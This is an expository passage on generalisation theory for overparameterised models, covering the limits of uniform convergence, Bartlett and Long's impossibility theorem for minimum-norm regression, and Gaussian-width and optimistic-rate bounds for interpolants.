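The classifier gets only about one new input in 25,000 wrong. But it has memorised its training set, so reversing the sign of the noise coordinates in that set makes it misclassify every example.

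### Why the reversed set cannot be ignored

A Gaussian vector and its negative have the same distribution, so the reversed set S′ is exactly as likely as the original training set S. If the algorithm had trained on S′, it would have returned an equally good classifier that failed on S.

Zhang and colleagues' experiments had given a reason to restrict uniform convergence to the predictors that training finds. Nagarajan and Kolter considered the strongest such restriction. For any collection G of training sets with a total probability of at least 1 − δ, they discarded the remaining sets as unlucky draws and kept only the predictors that the algorithm returns on sets in G. The tightest two-sided uniform bound is then the largest difference between risk and empirical risk for any of these predictors on any sample in G.

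Now draw a training set S at random and let h be the predictor learned from it. Four things each fail with probability at most δ:

- S is in G.
- S′ is in G, because S′ has the same distribution as S.
- The risk of h is at most a small number ε.
- h misclassifies all of S′.

By the union bound, all four hold together with probability at least 1 − 4δ, which is positive if δ is below 1/4. So for some sample in G, the reduced class contains a predictor with risk at most ε and empirical risk 1 on that sample. The bound must therefore be at least 1 − ε.

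The reversed sets cannot all be discarded along with the other unlucky draws, because G may leave out only a share δ of the samples and must be the same for all predictors. Each predictor has a different reversed set, and every sample is the reverse of another, so leaving out all the reversed sets would leave G empty.

The usual norm-based bound is also uninformative here. The weight vector has length 6√n and the margins are about 36, so the bound is about 1 before constants, however large n is. The theorem shows that describing the learned weights more precisely would not help. It also covers two-sided bounds that assign each predictor its own value, for instance from its norm. For most training sets, such a bound must assign the learned predictor a value of at least 1 − ε. The proof does not cover a formula that also depends on the training set, because it could give a small value for h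 and S and a large one for h and S′.

This argument differs from the 2018 one, in which label noise left only a narrow range for a useful bound. Here the gap is almost zero, so a bound could overestimate it a thousandfold and still guarantee better accuracy than guessing. The difficulty comes from the comparison with S′, so better constants would not help.

However, the same kind of failure also occurs with noisy labels. In *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019) proved that, for minimum-norm linear regression with Gaussian inputs, no class that contains the learned predictor with probability above 2/3 has a two-sided bound that converges to at most 1.5 times the Bayes risk. Reversing the label errors instead of the input noise shows why. The interpolant then misses each training label by twice the original error, so its empirical risk is four times the noise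 variance, while its risk may be close to the noise variance. Zhou and colleagues extended the result to many other interpolating algorithms.

In the 2019 example, increasing the training set from 10,000 to 160,000 examples while keeping 10 million noise coordinates would raise the error rate to about 16%, because the random term grows. Nagarajan and Kolter regard this as an artefact of letting the algorithm find the signal direction exactly, and they sketch a variant in which more data reduces the error. They also caution that uniform convergence may still work when training includes explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

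Setting the noise weights to zero would leave an excellent classifier with very few weights, and ordinary bounds would work for it. Those bounds would not apply to the classifier the algorithm returned, although Negrea and colleagues later built a proof method on such substitutes. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks have a similar structure, with a simple part that decides most predictions and a complicated part, specific to the training set, that matters only in small regions.

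### Two hyperspheres

To see whether ordinary training can produce the same effect, Nagarajan and Kolter ran an experiment without separate noise coordinates. The inputs have 1,000 coordinates and lie on two spheres centred at the origin, with radii 1 and 1.1. The label identifies the sphere each input is on. They trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units on between 4,096 and 65,536 examples, again until 99% of the examples had a margin of at least 10.

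The test error fell roughly as n^(−0.5). For the counterpart of the reversed set, they moved every training input radially onto the other sphere and switched its label. The inputs are uniform on both spheres, so this set is as likely as the original. The network misclassified all of it, even with more than 60,000 training examples. In plots, the decision boundary bulged around the training inputs far enough to include the nearest point on the other sphere. Near random test inputs, the boundary mostly ran between the spheres.

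Other researchers had already used these spheres to study adversarial examples. Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, points out that adversarial examples alone are not enough to make uniform convergence fail. The misclassified inputs must also correspond to the training set and form a set that could itself have been a random sample.

The effect disappeared when the outer sphere had radius 2, and the network classified all the moved inputs correctly. Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, explained why by analysing infinitely wide ReLU networks trained with squared error, with a bias (a trainable constant) only in the output layer. Such a network outputs c + r·g, where r is the input's distance from the origin, g depends only on the input's direction, and c is the same for every input.

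Suppose the network outputs 1 at a training input on the inner sphere, so g = 1 − c in that direction. At radius 1.1 the output is then 1.1 − 0.1c, which is correctly negative only if c is above 11. For training inputs on the outer sphere, the corresponding threshold is 10. The network therefore misclassifies every moved input if c is below 10 and none if c is above 11. A larger output bias or more training data raises c. Finite networks with two hidden layers of 1,000 units showed the same abrupt change as the bias increased.

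Bachmann and colleagues concluded that the effect comes from data in which only the radius matters, and that it does not carry over directly to other data sets. The original network minimised a different loss from the one they analysed, but their analysis still makes the hypersphere experiment weak evidence about networks trained on photographs. The experiment does establish that standard training can make two-sided uniform convergence fail on a simple task.

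### Which direction matters

Bartlett and Long objected that the 2019 proof does not rule out using uniform convergence to guarantee good predictions. In the proof's example, a good predictor performs badly on some sample, but the guarantee only requires that bad predictors rarely perform well on a sample. On their reading, Nagarajan and Kolter had shown that uniform convergence cannot always be used to prove that an algorithm predicts poorly.

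This is correct for the example as stated. G can be chosen so that every predictor in the reduced class has a risk of at most ε, and then the risk cannot exceed the empirical risk by more than ε on any sample. A one-sided uniform bound of ε is therefore valid, but it is circular, because choosing the class requires already knowing that its predictors have low risk.

Nagarajan and Kolter had acknowledged that their theorem does not apply to purely one-sided bounds, but they argued that the existing methods are not purely one-sided. Bounds from the VC dimension, Rademacher complexity and covering numbers control both directions. PAC-Bayes bounds look like an exception because researchers usually state them only as upper limits on the risk, and the paper addresses them in a long appendix.

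PAC-Bayes methods consider a predictor drawn at random from a distribution Q, which may depend on the training data. If a is its average empirical risk and b its average risk, the methods put an upper limit on

a·ln(a/b) + (1 − a)·ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

This quantity is small only when a and b are close, whichever is larger. To get a bound for a single predictor h, one common technique centres Q on h and adds the differences between h and Q in risk and empirical risk. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that the result is at least

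0.22 · (tightest two-sided bound) − 0.78 · (empirical risk + generalisation gap),

where 0.22 is e^(−3/2) and the two-sided bound allows a failure probability of 3δ. In the linear example, this comes to about 0.22. That is far above the true risk but still better than guessing, so for this technique the appendix proves less than the "nearly vacuous" of the paper's introduction. For a second technique, which uses margins to pass from Q to h, the corresponding lower limit is close to 1.

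The appendix is a good answer for the methods of 2019, but it does not show that one-sided methods are impossible. Nagarajan and Kolter suspected that no strictly one-sided version of PAC-Bayes exists for single predictors, but did not prove it.

Glasgow, Wei and colleagues (2022) gave a stronger answer in *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails*. They pointed out that the designer of a bound does not know the true distribution in advance. In the linear example, the algorithm has to learn the direction of the signal. They therefore required the class to contain the learned predictor with probability at least 3/4 under each of several distributions. Two distributions with opposite signals are enough to make one-sided uniform convergence fail.

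In the 2019 example, reversing the signal of every training input while keeping the noise and the labels gives a typical sample from the opposite distribution, so the class must contain most predictors learned from such samples. The predictor learned from this reversed sample has signal weights of −2nu and the same noise weights as before. On the original training set, y(w·x) is about −4 + 32 = 28, so the predictor classifies every example correctly. On new inputs from the original distribution, y(w·x) is about −4, so the predictor is almost always wrong. This combination of perfect training accuracy and very poor test accuracy is the failure that Bartlett and Long had found missing.

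Glasgow and colleagues proved this for classifiers whose margin is nearly the largest that the training set allows, with noise vectors of fixed length. They proved a similar result for a two-layer neural network. Bounds that shrink as an inverse power of the margin also fail. In the example, the good and bad predictors have weight vectors of the same length, but their margins are about 36 and 28, respectively. A bound proportional to 1/margin must be close to 1 for the bad predictor, so it is about 0.78 for the good one.

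Yet they proved that, in the same setting, every classifier with a nearly maximal margin predicts well if the signal is strong enough relative to the noise. A classifier with half the maximal margin may be useless. The guarantee works because it compares the margin with the largest one attainable on that training set, which a bound based only on the margin's size does not do.

The one-sided objection therefore holds for a single known distribution, but uniform convergence still fails once the class has to serve both signal directions. Other kinds of bound can still hold. The algorithm would almost never return the bad predictor on data from the original distribution. A uniform bound has to cover that predictor anyway, but a bound on the algorithm's actual output does not. A formula that always returned ε would be valid for that output under both distributions. Bartlett and Long's own theorem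 concerns bounds that need to hold only for the predictor the algorithm returns.

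## 2020: the impossibility theorem of Bartlett and Long

Bartlett and Long studied generalisation bounds for minimum-norm linear regression that depend only on the learned predictor, the number of training examples and the confidence level. They proved that any such bound that satisfies one mild condition and is valid for every distribution of unit scale stays above a constant on some distributions where the excess risk tends to zero.

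The proof uses two distributions that lead the algorithm to the same predictors. These predictors are nearly optimal on the first distribution but clearly not on the second. The formula has the same value in both cases, so it has to be large enough for the second distribution.

### The statement

Let z = (x, y) combine an input x with d coordinates and its real label y. A distribution has unit scale if every vector u with d + 1 coordinates satisfies

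E exp( u·(z − Ez) ) ≤ exp( ‖u‖²/2 ).

A standard normal distribution satisfies this with equality. The condition implies that the variance is at most 1 in every direction.

A valid bound ε(h, n, δ) must be at least as large as the interpolant's excess risk, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every n and every such distribution. Its value may depend, for example, on h's place in a hierarchy of models, and its formula may come from uniform convergence or any other method.

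The mild condition is that ε be "bounded antimonotonic". This means that there is a constant K ≥ 1 such that

ε(h, n₂, δ) ≤ K·ε(h, n₁, δ) whenever n₂/2 ≤ n₁ ≤ n₂.

Under this condition, doubling the number of examples n can raise the bound for a fixed predictor h by at most a factor of K. A bound that falls as n grows, for fixed h, meets the condition with K = 1. Most familiar bounds fall in this way, including the spectral bounds that Nagarajan and Kolter measured, which rose with n only because the norms of the trained networks rose.

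Bartlett and Long proved that, for every valid bound with this property, there are positive constants c₀ to c₄ and unit-scale distributions P₁, P₂, … with Gaussian inputs for which the following holds whenever δ < c₁. Here h is the interpolant learned from n examples drawn from Pₙ.

- For all large enough n, the excess risk of h is at most c₀/√n with probability at least 1 − δ.
- For most n, ε(h, n, δ) > c₂ with probability at least 1/2.

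Bartlett and Long make "most" precise by dividing the whole numbers into blocks from s² to (s + 1)² − 1. Beyond c₄·ln(1/δ), exceptions make up at most a fraction c₃/ln(1/δ) of each block.

### The construction with 1,000 examples

The proof starts from a distribution D on which overfitting is benign. Its inputs are Gaussian with d coordinates, where d is √n rounded down and then raised to the fourth power, so it grows like n². For n = 1,000, d is 923,521. One direction has variance 1/81 and every other direction has variance 1/d². The label is w*·x plus Gaussian noise of variance σ² = 1/81, where w* is any vector of length 1. In terms of effective ranks, D has one strong direction and many weak ones that absorb the noise.

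The second distribution, Q, has only 2,000 possible inputs, drawn once from D, each with probability 1/2,000. Each time an input comes up, it gets a fresh label according to D's rule, so the same input can appear with different labels. The best predictor is still w*·x, and its risk is σ².

Suppose the learner draws a sample from Q whose size has a Poisson distribution with mean 2,000·ln 2, or about 1,386. The Poissonisation lemma then implies that the number of times each input appears is Poisson with mean ln 2, independently of the others. With a fixed sample size, the counts would depend on one another, since an extra draw of one input leaves one fewer for the rest. A Poisson variable with mean ln 2 is 0 with probability 1/2 and 1 with probability (ln 2)/2, or 0.347. So about 1,000 of the 2,000 inputs never appear, 693 appear exactly once and 307 appear more than once.

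Half of all future cases from Q therefore involve an input from the training set. If that input appeared once, the interpolant predicts its noisy training label. A new label for the same input has independent noise, so the expected squared error is 2σ², compared with σ² for the best predictor. Inputs that appeared once make up 35% of future cases and so add 0.35σ² to the excess risk. Bartlett and Long need only this part, because it is already a constant share of the noise variance. Inputs that appeared several times add another 0.07σ², for a total of about 0.42σ².

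### Averaging repeated labels

No function can fit two different labels for the same input. For such samples, Bartlett and Long define the interpolant as the shortest weight vector that minimises the squared training error. For a repeated input, the squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the average of its labels. Replacing all the copies with a single copy that has the average label therefore leaves the interpolant unchanged. Bartlett and Long call the reduced sample the compression of the original. Here, compression reduces the sample from about 1,386 examples to about 1,000.

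The third distribution, P, produces examples that look like those in a compressed sample from Q. Its inputs are Gaussian, exactly as in D, and never repeat. Each input's label is the average of Z labels drawn by D's rule, where Z is drawn from the Poisson distribution with mean ln 2, discarding zeros. Averaging reduces the noise, so the Bayes risk under P is only 0.834σ².

The 2,000 inputs of Q are independent Gaussian draws. Each one enters the compressed sample with probability 1/2, independently of its value and of the other inputs. The label of an input that enters is an average of the same kind that P produces. A compressed sample with r examples is therefore an ordinary sample of r independent examples from P, where r is the number of heads in 2,000 fair coin flips, with mean 1,000 and standard deviation 22. Averaged over the random choice of the 2,000 inputs, the predictor h and the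 number r have exactly the same joint distribution for both kinds of sample.

Under P this predictor is nearly optimal. Estimating the weight of the strong direction from 1,000 noisy labels adds about a thousandth of the noise variance to the risk. The noise stored in the weak directions adds about as much, since there are about 924 times as many weak directions as examples. The table gives the risks in multiples of σ².

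| | Q | P |
|---|---|---|
| Possible inputs | 2,000 fixed points | a continuum |
| Training examples | about 1,386 | about 1,000 |
| Distinct training inputs | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Bayes risk | 1 | 0.834 |
| Empirical risk of the interpolant | 0.279 | 0 |
| Risk of the interpolant | 1.418 | 0.836 |
| Excess risk of the interpolant | 0.418 | 0.002 |

### From Q to P

A valid bound must hold under Q, so with probability close to 1 − δ its value ε(h, 1,386, δ) is at least about 0.42σ². Since 1,000 lies between half of 1,386 and 1,386, the antimonotonic condition gives

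ε(h, 1,000, δ) ≥ 0.42σ²/K.

The same predictors arise with the same probabilities under P, where the actual sample size is 1,000, so the bound is just as large under P. The true excess risk there is about 0.002σ². Even with K = 1, the bound is more than 200 times too large, and this factor increases with n.

The theorem covers most n rather than all n because r is random, and the argument limits the probability that the bound is too small only on average over r. For large n, this average is at most about δ. By Markov's inequality, the sample sizes at which the probability exceeds 1/2 have a total weight of at most 2δ. The sizes within √n of n each have a weight of at least about 0.2/√n, so no more than about 5δ of them can be exceptions, which is a quarter when δ = 0.05. Bartlett and Long use the same P throughout each block, so these sample sizes all share one distribution. Their theorem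 allows a larger share of exceptions, c₃/ln(1/δ), because it must also cover moderate n, where an error term of order 1/n still matters.

### Loose but not vacuous

The constant in the theorem is modest, at most 0.42σ² for the values that Bartlett and Long chose, and other values do not increase it much. With 1.5 draws per possible input instead of 0.69, the excess risk under Q rises to 0.52σ². With more draws than that, it falls again because more of the labels get averaged.

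An excess-risk bound of 0.42σ² would still be informative. Under P it would guarantee a risk of at most 1.25σ², which is 1.5 times the Bayes risk. If w* points along the strong direction, predicting zero for every input has an excess risk of σ², so the bound would show that the interpolant does better. The theorem shows that valid model-dependent bounds cannot establish convergence to the Bayes risk, but it does not show that they are vacuous.

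Bartlett and Long proved that, for minimum-norm linear regression, no model-dependent bound approaches the Bayes risk on every distribution where the interpolant's risk does. Approaching the Bayes risk is the stronger standard in the 2018 squeeze argument. Their proof leaves open whether such a bound could meet the weaker standard of beating a guess.

### What the formula may use

In the example, a sample from Q contains about 386 repeated draws, while a sample from P contains none. The proof therefore does not cover a formula that takes the whole training set as input, because its value could differ between the two cases.

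Some summaries state the result more broadly. Belkin wrote in the 2021 survey, just before rejecting every kind of capacity term, that the result "proved that no good bounds can exist for a broad range of models". Bartlett and Long conclude more cautiously that bounds which depend only on the learned predictor are too loose to establish benign overfitting, and that doing so requires additional information, "such as properties of the covariance". The training set also provides additional information.

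Several standard bounds fall outside the theorem because they use information from the training set that the predictor doesn't contain. Rademacher complexity measured on the training inputs depends on those inputs, and margin bounds depend on the share of training examples with small margins. The penalty r/√n for kernel machines is model-dependent only because the Gaussian and Laplacian kernels give every input a feature vector of length 1. For linear regression in general, the bound has to multiply the norm by the typical length of the inputs, which can be estimated from the training set but not from the predictor.

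Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, pointed out that the bounds ruled out by the theorem also cannot depend on the empirical risk or the noise level. They considered the empirical risk crucial, because their own bounds apply only to predictors that fit the training data exactly. In the example, the empirical risk is zero under P but 0.279σ² under Q, where repeated inputs have conflicting labels, so a bound that requires zero empirical risk would not apply to the samples from Q.

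Merely adding the empirical risk to the formula is not enough, however. Many classical bounds have the form

risk ≤ empirical risk + penalty(h, n, δ).

Under Q the generalisation gap is 1.418σ² − 0.279σ², or about 1.14σ², so a valid penalty must be at least that large. If the penalty does not increase with n, it is at least 1.14σ² under P too. The empirical risk under P is zero, so the bound on the risk is at least 1.14σ², which is 36% above the true value of 0.836σ². This discrepancy is much smaller than a factor of 200, but it still rules out convergence to the Bayes risk.

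Koehler and colleagues also noted that the theorem concerns excess risk, whereas their bounds concern the generalisation gap. Excess risk is hard to bound from above for reasons unrelated to interpolation. Suppose someone draws a billion labelled examples from D, and the learner then samples 1,000 times from this fixed stock. The chance of any repeat is about 1 in 2,000, so the training set looks just like one drawn from D. But every input now has a single permanent label. Some extremely complicated function predicts all these labels perfectly, so the Bayes risk is zero and the interpolant's entire risk of about σ² is excess risk, whereas almost none of it is under D.

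No formula can distinguish the two cases, even if it uses the whole training set, so an excess-risk bound that is valid for both must be roughly σ² under D. The same would be true for ridge regression, or for someone who already knew w*. The argument does not need the antimonotonic condition. It relies on the comparison with the best of all possible functions, because a finite sample cannot show whether unexplained variation is noise or a pattern too complicated to detect.

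The comparison of Q with P therefore applies to the risk itself, not only to the excess risk used in the theorem. The interpolant's risk is 1.418σ² under Q and 0.836σ² under P, and this difference does not depend on what counts as noise. With K = 1, a model-dependent bound on the risk must be about 1.7 times the true risk under P.

### How much depends on the conditions

The antimonotonic condition connects a sample of 1,386 examples from Q with one of 1,000 from P. Without it, a formula could have a large value for a predictor learned from 1,386 examples and a small value for the same predictor learned from 1,000. In this construction the squared norm of the interpolant is proportional to the number of distinct inputs, so a designer who knew the covariance and the noise level could compare the norm with n and infer that a quarter of the examples were repeats. The condition excludes formulas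 that rise so sharply with n. Nearly all proposed bounds fall with n for a fixed predictor, so it excludes few of them.

The range of distributions that the bound must cover matters more. The argument works only if the bound has to hold under Q, where the inputs are a finite set and half of all future inputs are already in the training set. Q would be a strange model of photographs, but bounds derived from Rademacher complexity apply to such distributions as much as to any other. Assuming that inputs never repeat exactly rules out Q. Blurring each of the 2,000 inputs slightly would not restore the argument, because two nearly identical inputs with different labels force the interpolant to have very large weights, which makes it a different predictor. The theorem also does not apply to a bound that is claimed to hold only for Gaussian inputs.

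A valid bound needs to hold only for distributions of unit scale, so the proof must also show that Q has unit scale. It might not, because in the direction of any one of its 2,000 inputs, Q has a rare outlier, namely that input. The parts of the inputs in the weak directions must therefore be short, and a variance of 1/d² per direction makes them about 0.001 long. In an earlier preprint, Bartlett and Long stated the result for any sequence of covariances with eigenvalues of at most 1/2 and did not check the scale of Q. In the published version, they treat only the eigenvalues described above and prove that Q has unit scale except with probability of order 1/n. They thank Andrea Montanari for alerting them to a flaw in an earlier version. They do not describe the flaw, but the missing check is a likely candidate.

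The distributions P₁, P₂, … change from one block of sample sizes to the next, and their number of coordinates grows like n². The theorem therefore does not show that a bound stays loose on a single fixed distribution as the sample grows. Bartlett and Long list that case as an open question. Benign overfitting typically occurs when the dimension grows, however, so the restriction is less artificial than it may appear.

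Gastpar and colleagues, who later proved an impossibility result for bounds that use the whole training set, list the changing distributions as one of the theorem's limitations. They also mistakenly describe the theorem as a result about bounds based on uniform convergence. Bartlett and Long state that how the bound was derived does not matter, and their proof assumes nothing about the bound except that it is valid and meets the antimonotonic condition.

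Finally, the theorem concerns only minimum-norm regression. The proof relies on this algorithm returning the same predictor for a sample and for its compression. Kernel interpolants share this property because they are minimum-norm regression in a larger space. Extending the theorem to a particular kernel would still require distributions on which overfitting is benign for that kernel, and these may not exist when the number of coordinates is fixed. A neural network trained by stochastic gradient descent generally lacks the property. A photo that occurs three times in the training set affects the weights three times in every pass, so the network usually ends up with different weights than if the photo had occurred once. Bartlett and Long proved nothing about networks, and they note that benign overfitting is much less well understood there than in linear regression.

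### The fixed-design argument

In the 2021 survey *Deep learning*, Bartlett and colleagues present a shorter argument based on the same idea, which applies to fewer bounds but gives a larger constant. They keep the n training inputs and draw a new label for each. The fixed-design risk is the expected error on these new labels. An interpolant repeats the old label at every input, so its fixed-design risk is 2σ² on average and its excess risk is σ². Here all of the future inputs come from the training set, compared with only half under Q.

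The survey reviews bounds that measure the capacity of a neural network by the size of its weights. Their proofs allow for the worst possible set of inputs and use nothing about how the inputs are distributed, so the same bounds also hold for the fixed-design risk. To see what this implies, let f* be the best predictor and split the interpolant's excess risk into three differences:

- the fixed-design risk of h minus its empirical risk,
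- the empirical risk of h minus that of f*,
- the empirical risk of f* minus its fixed-design risk.

The complexity penalty is an upper limit on the first difference. The second difference is never positive, because h has no training error, and the third is zero on average. The penalty must therefore average at least σ², however large the training set is. The first difference actually averages 2σ², so a bound of this type cannot guarantee a risk below twice the Bayes risk.

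This obstacle arises only when the labels are noisy. If some function of fixed complexity predicts every label exactly, the interpolant of lowest complexity is no more complex than that function, so classical bounds on its risk tend to zero as the training set grows. With noise, the interpolant has to become more complex as it memorises more labels, and these bounds cannot account for how rarely the memorised inputs will recur.

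Bartlett and colleagues accurately restate the 2020 theorem as a result about excess-risk bounds that depend only on properties of the learned predictor and do not increase too quickly with the sample size. They conclude that an analysis of benign overfitting must use additional information. Later in their survey, they write that uniform convergence alone cannot explain why interpolants of noisy data predict well. The word "alone" is essential because the theorem restricts what a bound may depend on, not how someone proves it. A proof can combine uniform convergence with knowledge of the input distribution, as Koehler and colleagues did for Gaussian inputs.

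## 2020 to 2022: norm-based bounds that do account for interpolation

Despite the impossibility results of 2019 and 2020, researchers soon found two ways to use uniform convergence to analyse minimum-norm regression. One replaces the interpolant with a simpler predictor for part of the argument. The other considers only predictors that fit the training data exactly, and led to a bound that tends to the Bayes risk.

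### A surrogate without label noise

Negrea and colleagues compare the learned predictor h with a surrogate q, a second predictor that exists only in the proof. Writing R for risk and R̂ for empirical risk, they split the generalisation gap of h as follows:

R(h) − R̂(h) = [R(h) − R(q)] + [R(q) − R̂(q)] + [R̂(q) − R̂(h)].

Uniform convergence is needed only for the gap of the surrogate, R(q) − R̂(q).

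For minimum-norm regression, Negrea and colleagues take q to be the interpolant of the same inputs with noise-free labels. This q is the projection of the true weights w* onto the span of the training inputs, so computing it would require knowing w*. It is never longer than w*, whereas h gets longer as it fits more label errors. On the training inputs, q predicts exactly what w* predicts, so its empirical risk is the average squared label error, about σ². Its risk is σ² plus the loss from the part of w* outside that span. They proved that the risk and empirical risk are close for all such surrogates at once, under the conditions for benign overfitting in Bartlett and colleagues' theorem.

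The difference in empirical risk, R̂(q) − R̂(h), brings the noise level into the bound. It stays near σ² however large the training set is, because h has no training error. The difference in risk, R(h) − R(q), measures the harm from memorising the noise, and Negrea and colleagues rely on the direct calculation by Bartlett and colleagues for this term. Uniform convergence therefore accounts only for the lost signal and does not explain why memorising the noise does so little harm. An earlier version of the paper claimed a new risk bound under weaker conditions, but Alexander Tsigler found that one of its lemmas lacked a hypothesis.

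Their other example has no label noise to remove. The inputs are strings of 100 bits, and the label says whether at most half of the bits are ones. The learned classifier is wrong only on strings whose complement (the string with every bit flipped) was in the training set. It is almost perfect on new strings but misclassifies the complemented training set, so two-sided uniform convergence fails as it does with Nagarajan and Kolter's reversed noise. The surrogate discards the first k bits of each training string and redraws them at random for every prediction, so it misclassifies the complement of a training string with probability only about 2^(−k). With 10,000 training strings, the bound on the expected risk is 0.14 for k = 20 and 0.00013 for k = 30.

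A surrogate can also depend too little on the data. Negrea and colleagues warn that a surrogate that does not depend on the data at all belongs to a class with a single member. Uniform convergence holds trivially for such a class, and the decomposition is then a tautology.

### Interpolants inside a norm ball

Zhou and colleagues kept the learned predictor and changed the class instead. They studied linear regression with a few strong features, which determine the label, and many weak ones. For each sample size n, the number of weak features tends to infinity while their total variance stays fixed. Suppose there are 10,000 examples, ten strong features with variance 1 each, and weak features with a total variance of 100. Let the noise variance be 1 and w* put a weight of 1 on a single strong feature.

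The squared norm of the interpolant is then about 101, according to a formula in Zhou and colleagues' proof, with 1 from the signal and 100 from the noise. As in Bartlett and colleagues' analysis, each label error e adds e/100 times the weak part of its input to the weights. The weak part has squared length 100, so each error adds e²/100 to the squared norm. The 10,000 errors have an average square of 1, so together they add 100.

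The usual approach would bound the gap for every predictor with a squared norm of at most 101, but this ball contains some very bad predictors. We can construct one from w* by adding 7 to the weight of a different strong feature, then choosing weak weights of length 7 to cancel as much of this change as possible on the training inputs. They can cancel a tenth of it. The squared norm is then 1 + 49 + 49 = 99, the risk is 1 + 7² = 50, and the empirical risk is 1 + 6.3², or about 40.7. Any uniform bound on the gap over the ball must therefore be at least 9.3, although predicting zero for every input has a risk of only 2. Zhou and colleagues proved that the largest gap in the ball tends to infinity if the total weak variance grows more slowly than n.

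This bad predictor also has very high training error, so it is not an interpolant. Zhou and colleagues therefore restricted the class to those predictors in the ball that have zero training error. Learning theorists had long used this restriction for noise-free problems, including in Leslie Valiant's original definition of learnability.

Any interpolant differs from the shortest one by a vector orthogonal to all training inputs. If such a vector changes a strong weight, weak weights ten times as long must cancel the effect on the training set. An orthogonal vector of squared length 1 can therefore add only about 0.01 to the risk, and an interpolant with squared norm B² has a risk of at most about

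1 + 0.01·(B² − 101).

An interpolant 10% longer than the minimum has a squared norm of 122 and a risk of at most about 1.21. One twice as long as the minimum can have a risk of up to 4. Zhou and colleagues proved more generally that the worst risk among interpolants up to α times as long as the shortest tends to α²σ². Training therefore does not have to find the exact minimum for interpolation to be nearly harmless, but interpolation alone does not guarantee a low risk.

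They suggested that a similar bound might hold much more widely:

risk of any interpolant with norm at most B ≤ B²·E‖x‖²/n + a term that tends to zero.

The coefficient of the main term is exactly 1, as the squeeze argument from 2018 requires.

### The Gaussian-width theorem

Koehler and colleagues proved this for Gaussian inputs with any covariance Σ, when the labels are w*·x plus independent Gaussian noise. Their theorem covers any compact set 𝒦 of weight vectors, not just balls. It measures a set S by its Gaussian width,

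W(S) = E max |s·H| over all s in S,

where H is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. A set has a large width if it usually contains a member that aligns well with random noise. Let rad(S) be the length of the longest vector in S.

The theorem allows any split of the covariance into k strong directions and a remainder Σ₂. Let 𝒦₂ contain the vectors Σ₂^(1/2)w for all w in 𝒦, so that their lengths reflect their effect on predictions. For δ ≤ 1/4, with probability at least 1 − δ, every w in 𝒦 that fits the training data exactly satisfies

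R(w) ≤ ((1 + β)/n) · [ W(𝒦₂) + (rad(𝒦₂) + ‖Σ₂^(1/2)w*‖)·√(2 ln(32/δ)) ]²,

where β = C(√(ln(1/δ)/n) + √(k/n)) must be at most 1 and C is a constant no larger than 66.

For a ball of radius B, the width is at most B·√T, where T is the total variance of the weak directions. If there are many weak directions of similar variance, the other terms in the bracket are comparatively small, and the bound becomes B²T/n times a factor that tends to 1.

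The proof represents the error in the weights by the vector v = Σ^(1/2)(w − w*), so that R(w) = σ² + ‖v‖². An exact fit means Zv = e, where e is the vector of label errors and Z is a matrix with n rows and independent standard normal entries. The problem is to find the longest solution v of these n equations that the class allows. With a vector u of Lagrange multipliers, one for each equation, this becomes a max-min problem in which Z appears only in the product u·Zv.

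Gordon's theorem, a comparison inequality for Gaussian processes from 1985, allows the proof to replace this product with

‖u‖(H·v) + ‖v‖(G·u),

where H and G are independent standard normal vectors. If an upper limit holds with high probability for the new problem, it also does for the original one. In the new problem, the n equations reduce to the single condition

‖ ‖v‖G − e ‖ ≤ H·v.

The vectors G and e are nearly orthogonal and have squared lengths of about n and nσ². The square of the left-hand side is therefore about n(‖v‖² + σ²), which is n times the risk. So the risk is at most about (H·v)²/n, and H·v cannot exceed the width of the class by much. The left-hand side already includes the noise variance, so the proof does not have to add it separately and loses no constant.

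### A capacity term that contains the noise

In the example, the formula gives 101 · 100/10,000 = 1.01. The Bayes risk is 1, and the interpolant's true risk is about 1.001. Koehler and colleagues' published guarantee for the interpolant is looser, at 1.21 before corrections, because it bounds the norm by 1 + 10 = 11 rather than using its actual value, √101. Both versions tend to the Bayes risk if the weak variance grows more slowly than n.

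In his 2021 survey, Belkin objected that a capacity term would have to reflect the noise level "magically". Here the term reflects the noise through its dependence on the norm. If the noise variance is 4, the squared norm is about 401 and the formula gives 4.01. Without noise, the squared norm is about 1 and the formula gives 0.01.

The reason is that the interpolant contains a ridge regression. With very many weak features, its squared norm times T/n equals the smallest possible value of

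(training error of the strong features alone) + (T/n)·(squared length of their weights).

In the example, ten strong features cannot fit 10,000 random errors, so the training error is about 0.999, and the penalty adds 0.01. The interpolant has zero training error, but its norm reflects how badly the strong features fit.

The formula also answers Belkin's 2019 remark that there was "no reason" for sufficiently tight uniform bounds to exist, though for Gaussian linear regression rather than the kernel machines of the 2018 experiments.

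We can evaluate the formula without knowing the noise level or w*. The norm is that of the learned predictor, and the average squared length of the training inputs estimates their total variance. If we don't separate strong from weak directions, the total variance is 110 and the formula gives 1.11, still well below the value of 2 for predicting zero.

At this sample size, the formula only approximates the theorem's guarantee. With ten strong directions, δ = 0.05 and C = 66, β would be about 3.2, which is more than the theorem allows. Reducing β to 1 requires about 100,000 examples, and reducing it to 0.01 requires about a billion. The main coefficient meets the standard set by the squeeze, but the proven correction to it shrinks slowly as the sample grows.

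### Predictors that fit part of the noise

Koehler and colleagues' theorem does not apply to a predictor with even a tiny training error. Zhou, Koehler and colleagues (2021), in *Optimistic Rates*, removed this restriction. For the same Gaussian model they proved that, up to small corrections, every weight vector w satisfies

R(w) ≤ ( √R̂(w) + ‖w‖·√(T/n) )².

The name refers to an older kind of bound that improves when the training error is small. For Gaussian data, the new proof reduces the very large factor in earlier versions to 1. The bound holds for all norms at once, so one can use the norm that training produced.

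In the running example, let a predictor consist of w* plus weak weights that memorise a given share of each label error. With enough weak features, the memorised part has almost no effect on new inputs, so the true risk is 1 in every row.

| Share of each error memorised | Empirical risk | Squared norm | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.00 | 1 | 1.21 |
| a quarter | 0.56 | 7.25 | 1.04 |
| half | 0.25 | 26 | 1.02 |
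| all | 0 | 101 | 1.01 |

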